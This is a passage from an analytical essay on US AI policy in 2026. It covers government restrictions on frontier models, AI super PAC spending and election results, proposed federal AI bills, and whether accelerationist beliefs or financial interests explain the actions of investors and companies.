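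The administration may have treated the two companies differently to punish Anthropic, as Londoño had feared, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but Anthropic's model was already on sale and somebody had reported a way around its filters. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, which could explain both cases without any intent to punish Anthropic.

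Accelerationists helped to remove President Biden, whose order made companies report their work. Within eighteen months, Trump's officials were deciding when the public could use a new model. Masnick calls this "a much dumber and much worse version" of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of, and notes that the two investors had not objected. Biden's order never took a model off the market, but no model of his time could do what Mythos does, so nobody knows how his officials would have reacted to one that could.

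The accelerationists' earlier victories made the episode worse for the industry. Because Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, companies had no published threshold, no deadline for a decision and no special procedure for appeal. Officials used an export power Congress had written for other purposes. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the new policy to Fortune in July as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

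The administration also drafted an order to create a body through which the leading AI companies would regulate themselves, as American stockbrokers do. The plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Leading the Future and Public First

While they argued over the president's orders, both sides were spending money to influence the next Congress. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife,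 Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

Sources give very different totals for all this spending because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
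| $170 million | Spending by crypto super PACs alone | White |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| About $100 million | What Leading the Future had at its launch, not what it spent | Stan |
| More than $100 million | A separate description of a pro-Trump operation that Sacks endorsed, not a count of spending | Basu |

The largest figure comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and about two-thirds of it is crypto money. The AI figure comes from White's database, and the crypto and AI amounts add up to almost exactly the combined total.

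More than a quarter of the AI money went into one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th district, in June. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second. Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten him and warned other legislators not to write similar laws. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will probably send someone with similar views to Congress. The result also doesn't show that the attacks caused Bores's defeat, since Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

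### The November results

In the general election on 3 November, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates expected to win. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

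Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claims too much, because Republicans whom Public First had supported also lost. Republicans did badly in close races, and the AI money on either side may have made little difference.

The technology industry's own account relies on its candidates' win rate. Fairshake, the main crypto network, which Andreessen Horowitz also helps to fund, said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White replies that most of those candidates were never in danger of losing. In her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. It could have lost every competitive race and still reported a success rate of 80 per cent. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

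Spending on safe seats can earn a donor goodwill and access to members of Congress, but it is poor evidence that voters agree with the donor. Altman, whose company's president was funding part of the campaign, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, most of which restricted construction in some way. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and few of them were voting on whether AI might escape human control. Such votes are also likely to be held where people are already angry. Still, these voters can block a data centre that an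 AI company needs, and a friendly president or a federal ban on state AI laws would not necessarily stop them.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump changed his tone several times that autumn. In the 14 September phone call with Jensen Huang, he called the warnings about AI a hoax. A few days later he announced that he would appoint a new AI czar, and Basu reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, was a possible candidate. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief over an investor suggests that the security officials who had intervened in June were still influential.

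In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He discussed them with President Xi in Shenzhen that month, and said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details, Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

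These statements are consistent if Trump will accept voluntary tests, private deals with companies and an understanding with China, but not a permanent regulator with legal powers. That position would also match what his administration did in June. Accelerationists have a president who shares their dislike of rules, but that does not protect them from sudden decisions by his officials.

Members of Congress wanted something firmer. By 4 December they had put forward three large proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

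- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force.

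Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety campaigners objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

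Schiff's bill contains the compulsory approval that Sacks had worked to keep out of Trump's order. All three bills let states set stricter rules, which accelerationists had spent two years trying to prevent. None had become law. If Congress passed one, Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override his veto.

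## How far the ideas explain what companies and governments did

Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and their allies used the language of the Californian Ideology and accelerationism to argue for what they wanted from President Trump, and they got much of it until the spring of 2026. They may have persuaded him with those ideas, or investors, companies and officials might have done the same things for other reasons. A first step in judging this is to find out how many people in the industry hold such views.

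### What founders, researchers and the public think

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology founders and chief executives in the last week of February 2017. They picked 4,245 people at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 answered. Most respondents were millionaires. That week they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. They asked all three groups whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

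| Government should | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly but not redistribute | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

Few founders were strict libertarians. Only 24 per cent said they would like to live in a society where the government provides only defence and police, compared with 68 per cent of Republican donors. Most founders (82 per cent) supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 96 per cent supported same-sex marriage. But 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted unions to have less influence. They shared the Californian Ideology's dislike of regulation but not its hostility to the welfare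 state. Sam Altman's 2021 plan for a national dividend fits that combination.

Founders may oppose regulation only because it costs them money, so Broockman and colleagues also asked about industries in which the founders had no stake. Half of the respondents were asked whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's increases were fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' were. In the public sample, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair.

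In another test, founders opposed regulating finance, health insurance and oil more than Democrats did, by 0.083 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.095 for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. If founders were mainly protecting their own industry, the second gap should have been much larger than the first.

A March 2018 survey found that many computer science students at Stanford shared technology founders' political outlook before starting companies themselves. Of these students, 57 per cent wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 per cent of the university's biology students. But the computer science students did not share the founders' dislike of unions, so some of the founders' views may come from employing people.

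These results suggest that many founders sincerely dislike regulation. But the survey predates the AI boom and had no questions about AI catastrophe. It also covered ordinary founders, while the people who have shaped AI policy are a few much richer ones.

In 2016, 75 per cent of the founders surveyed supported Hillary Clinton and 9 per cent supported Trump. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, a Crooked Timber post by one of the survey's three authors, used Albert Hirschman's terms to ask whether such people would try to change the Democratic Party from within (voice) or leave it (exit). Andreessen, who had backed Clinton, later left. The survey makes his choice less surprising, because founders disagreed with Democrats mainly about regulation, and President Biden's officials were regulating both cryptocurrency and AI.

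AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent a faster one. The staff of AI companies are harder to survey, but in 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading ones signed a letter supporting SB 1047, the California safety bill that most of their employers opposed. Employees chose whether to sign, so the letter shows only that a substantial minority disagreed with their bosses.

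Trump's early AI policy didn't follow public opinion. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9 per cent preferred faster development. If beliefs explain the policy, they must be those of a few people who had the president's attention.

### Five explanations

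Belief has four main rivals as an explanation. Each should leave different traces in the record.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Belief | People keep to their view when it costs them money or friends, and oppose restrictions whoever imposes them |
| Profit | Companies take the side that suits what they sell |
| Access to power | People back politicians who listen to them, and stay quiet when those politicians do what they once condemned |
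| Rivalry with China | Governments restrict whatever might help China, even when American companies lose sales |
| Technical opportunity | Money arrives when a method starts to work, whatever the investors believe |

Profit explains well which side American companies took in a dispute over open models in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones that cost less than a tenth as much to use as Claude Fable 5. American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days. In *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview in *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横), the legal scholar Zheng Ge described the companies' positions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and 22 others signed a letter supporting open models. Many of them sell chips, servers or cloud services, and cheap models increase demand for all three. Anthropic, which charges for access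 to its closed models, did not sign.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had moved to OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist". He argued that they reduce the leading laboratories' profits, leaving less to spend on the next model, and he was surprised that self-described accelerationists cheered them. The researcher Nathan Lambert replied that open models slow the leading laboratories' earnings but speed up the spread of AI through the economy. Both men are right, because accelerationism doesn't specify what should go faster. A company can therefore choose whichever interpretation suits its business.

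Rivalry with China explains some policies that Biden and Trump shared. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the government under both presidents the industry's "chief enabler", although Biden's officials were not accelerationists. But rivalry does not explain why Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China while Sacks wanted to loosen the controls and Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 there. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* predicted that the controls would tighten as accelerationists lost influence, which would make little sense if the accelerationists' main motive were fear of China. Sacks had an argument for selling the chips, but Nvidia also wanted to sell them.

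Technical opportunity best explains when most of the money came. Google, Microsoft and Meta greatly increased their spending after ChatGPT showed what language models could do. Sundar Pichai and Vinod Khosla also wrote about AI more enthusiastically after that, so the boom may have caused some of their optimism. Opportunity cannot explain Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind in 2010, when the method did not yet work. It also doesn't explain anyone's opinion of regulation, since a company can spend billions on AI and still ask the government to require licences, as Altman did in 2023.

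### Masnick's argument about access

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, thinks access to power mattered more to Andreessen and Ben Horowitz than principle did. He cites the July 2024 podcast on which they endorsed Trump and complained about their lack of access to the Biden administration. They had tried and failed to meet Biden, and Gary Gensler, the financial regulator who was pursuing cryptocurrency companies, had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet. But Trump had dined with them, and his daughter Ivanka had brought her children to Horowitz's house. Masnick says the two investors said nothing when Trump's officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

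Their silence is conspicuous given their earlier language. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* recalls that Andreessen had said Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists" of the last century. But Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) reported that some of Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley were loudly defending the restrictions rather than keeping quiet.

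The two investors have a reasonable defence. On the same podcast, Horowitz had said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." He objected to rules made before problems appeared, and by June 2026 models were finding serious flaws in the world's software. Their firm had also outlined its own federal AI law in late 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, so it had never opposed every rule. The testing system in Trump's order of 2 June was voluntary and reportedly left out open models, according to Techdirt, and many start-ups depend on those models. People with access to a president can also object in private, as Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had done in May, when Trump cancelled a signing ceremony.

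This defence works for the order of 2 June but not for the directive against Anthropic ten days later, which was compulsory and followed no published standard. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump to protect start-ups, which they call "Little Tech", from arbitrary government. Start-ups building on Fable lost access to it overnight, so by the investors' standard the directive was worse than anything Biden had done.

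Profit does not easily explain their silence either. The firm has invested in OpenAI, so it had a financial reason to object when the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The two men may have wanted to keep their access, or they may have feared that a government that had just taken one company's product off the market could do the same to another, but an outsider cannot tell which.

People who shared the investors' beliefs but had less to lose did object. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer complained that the administration's priority now seemed to be "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had given a similar warning about Trump's order. Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, had said before the restrictions that federal policy on the most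 advanced AI was on course to be worse than it had been under Biden.

This contrast supports Masnick's view that access, or the fear of losing it, affected what Andreessen and Horowitz said in June 2026. It does not support his larger claim that policy was never their real concern. People can hold a principle and still give it up when keeping it would hurt their interests. Their complaint about Gensler was also partly about policy, because their firm was among the largest investors in cryptocurrency. By their own account, they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had access to his administration but did not get the policies they wanted.

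Evans (2026) applied the same test to Anthropic and safety campaigners, laughing at them for asking for restrictions for years and then protesting when they got some. Anthropic has a better answer than the investors do, because it had asked for published rules that bind every company and publicly repeated that request while the government was restricting its models.

### The same circles on both sides

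Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei worked together at OpenAI, and both expected general AI. In the 2026 elections, Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, funded its rival, Public First. Their shared expectation cannot explain why they took opposite sides, and neither can Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis.

Andreessen's theory of bootleggers and Zheng's account of closed laboratories both predict that a large company will favour strict rules. Anthropic's behaviour fits, but OpenAI can pay for compliance at least as easily, and its president funded opponents of such rules. A difference in how dangerous the two companies' leaders think AI is, or in how far they trust governments to manage it, explains this split better than company size does.

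The comparison is imperfect because the two businesses differ in other ways. Anthropic sells mainly to companies, which may pay more for a reputation for safety, and by 2026 it was in a dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of Claude. Leading the Future also says it wants some rules. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that it backs candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

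Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have spent $115 million on the 2026 elections, according to Common Dreams. John O'Farrell, the first general partner the firm hired, criticizes them in a *New York Times* essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. He recalls Apple's 1984 television advertisement, in which an athlete throws a sledgehammer into Big Brother's screen, which he took as "a manifesto that technology could dismantle power". That is the central hope of the Californian Ideology, and O'Farrell now uses it to criticize his former colleagues. Someone who believes that technology should take power away from large institutions can reasonably see either a government regulator or a rich investment firm as the threat.

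### Chinese companies and Zheng Ge's argument

Chinese companies are also pursuing general AI, which suggests that the goal does not depend on Californian political traditions. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, has said since 2023 that the company's goal is general AI. Moonshot has the same aim. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate in the United States, so these companies are not cut off from American research, but neither grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog* or the Extropians' mailing list.

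Even the belief that nobody can stop AI is not unique to California. In a 2022 study cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared government AI papers from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Officials have their own reasons to write this way, since a government that calls a technology inevitable does not have to defend funding it.

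In *卢周来：技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身*, Lu Zhoulai (卢周来, 2026) says that capital drives American AI in search of financial gain, while Chinese AI follows a national strategy for industry, security and social stability. This contrast is too neat, since private investors funded DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the American government has intervened a good deal. Lu also expects AI to concentrate wealth so severely that American capitalism may collapse. He presents this as a criticism of right-wing accelerationists, though Marx hoped for something similar from free trade.

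The Chinese case shows that a company does not need Californian beliefs to join the race for general AI. It is weaker evidence about the people who started the race. Liang and Yang both founded their AI companies in 2023, after OpenAI had shown that large language models worked and that people would pay for them. The founders of DeepMind had no such evidence in 2010, so they needed some other reason to try.

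China also provides a test of the accelerationists' main argument about policy. American opponents of licensing say it would make the United States fall behind China in AI. China's own government has required a security assessment since August 2023 before companies offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Lambert, whom Zheng quotes, nevertheless thinks Chinese models are only three to five months behind American ones. Compulsory approval has therefore not kept Chinese companies far behind, though they might have been faster without it, and the assessments are mostly about political content.

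Zheng thinks the American schools of thought have more in common than they admit. He acknowledges the differences between Nick Land and the supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), but he told the journal 文化纵横 that both treat technology as a force of its own and politics as an obstacle that slows it down, and that both see the time democratic discussion takes as a delay to be avoided. The journal's introduction to the interview extends this comparison to effective altruism.

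Zheng's description is accurate for Land, who complained that political discussion always comes too late, and for much of what Andreessen has written. It is less accurate for effective altruists. Some of them do prefer decisions by experts, but the people they fund have spent years asking legislatures to pass laws that would slow the technology down, so they are not treating politics as an obstacle.

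Zheng accuses Amodei of "selective deceleration", or slowing down only other people. In July 2026 Amodei had called for tighter chip controls, action against companies that train their models on the output of others, and compulsory tests before release. Zheng argued that these measures would burden Chinese companies and open models but hardly affect Anthropic. He was right that a large company can pay for tests more easily than a university can. But he was speaking in August, and in the following months Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and delayed training its next model. Zheng could call the delay a gesture because it was short, but it did slow Amodei's own company.

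### How to tell a cause from a justification

People who want something for selfish reasons usually give more admirable reasons in public, so essays and speeches are poor evidence of motive. Pérez-Urbina counted the claims in 14 texts by AI leaders but deliberately did not speculate about the claims' effect on society.

Evidence helps show whether belief or profit explains a decision only if it would be more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. A sincere believer and a shrewd investor would both write an essay against regulation, so the essay leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now suppose, using invented figures, that a believer would set up an AI laboratory as a non-profit 30 per cent of the time and a profit-seeker 3 per cent of the time. If a founder chooses a non-profit, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of belief.

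Some kinds of evidence are especially useful:

- The person held the belief before having any financial interest in it.
- The person gave the same reasons in private, before the decision.
- Acting on the belief was costly.
- People with the same interests but different beliefs decided differently.

The founders' ideas explain the creation of OpenAI well. Altman gave his reasons for a new laboratory in private emails months before it existed, and the founders then set it up as a nonprofit, so they could not take profits from it. Profit and rivalry still played some part. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote that openness was useful for recruiting, so OpenAI's idealism also helped it compete with Google for researchers. The founders' motives in 2015 explain little of what the company did later, because it went on to raise billions of dollars and in 2025 gave its investors ordinary shares.

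Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that ideas influenced his decision, since he gave up shares by leaving. Andreessen's support for Trump is much weaker evidence. His firm had large investments in cryptocurrency and AI before he endorsed anyone, and the policies he asked for would have made those investments more valuable. He may believe every word of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", but his beliefs and his financial interests both gave him reason to support Trump, and nobody has published his private reasoning.

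A justification can also influence decisions. Investors who want less regulation need a public reason for it, and accelerationists supply several, such as the claims that faster cures would save lives and that the country risks losing to China. If Trump would not have acted without such a reason, it helped cause his decision, even if everyone who gave it to him was motivated by money.

To test this, historians would need to know what Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg told Trump before he cancelled the signing on 21 May 2026. If Trump simply dislikes regulation, he needed little persuading. Sacks reportedly warned about licensing, but a libertarian and an investor would both give that warning. A record of the calls would reveal more if it showed one of the three men asking for something that his beliefs required but his business did not.
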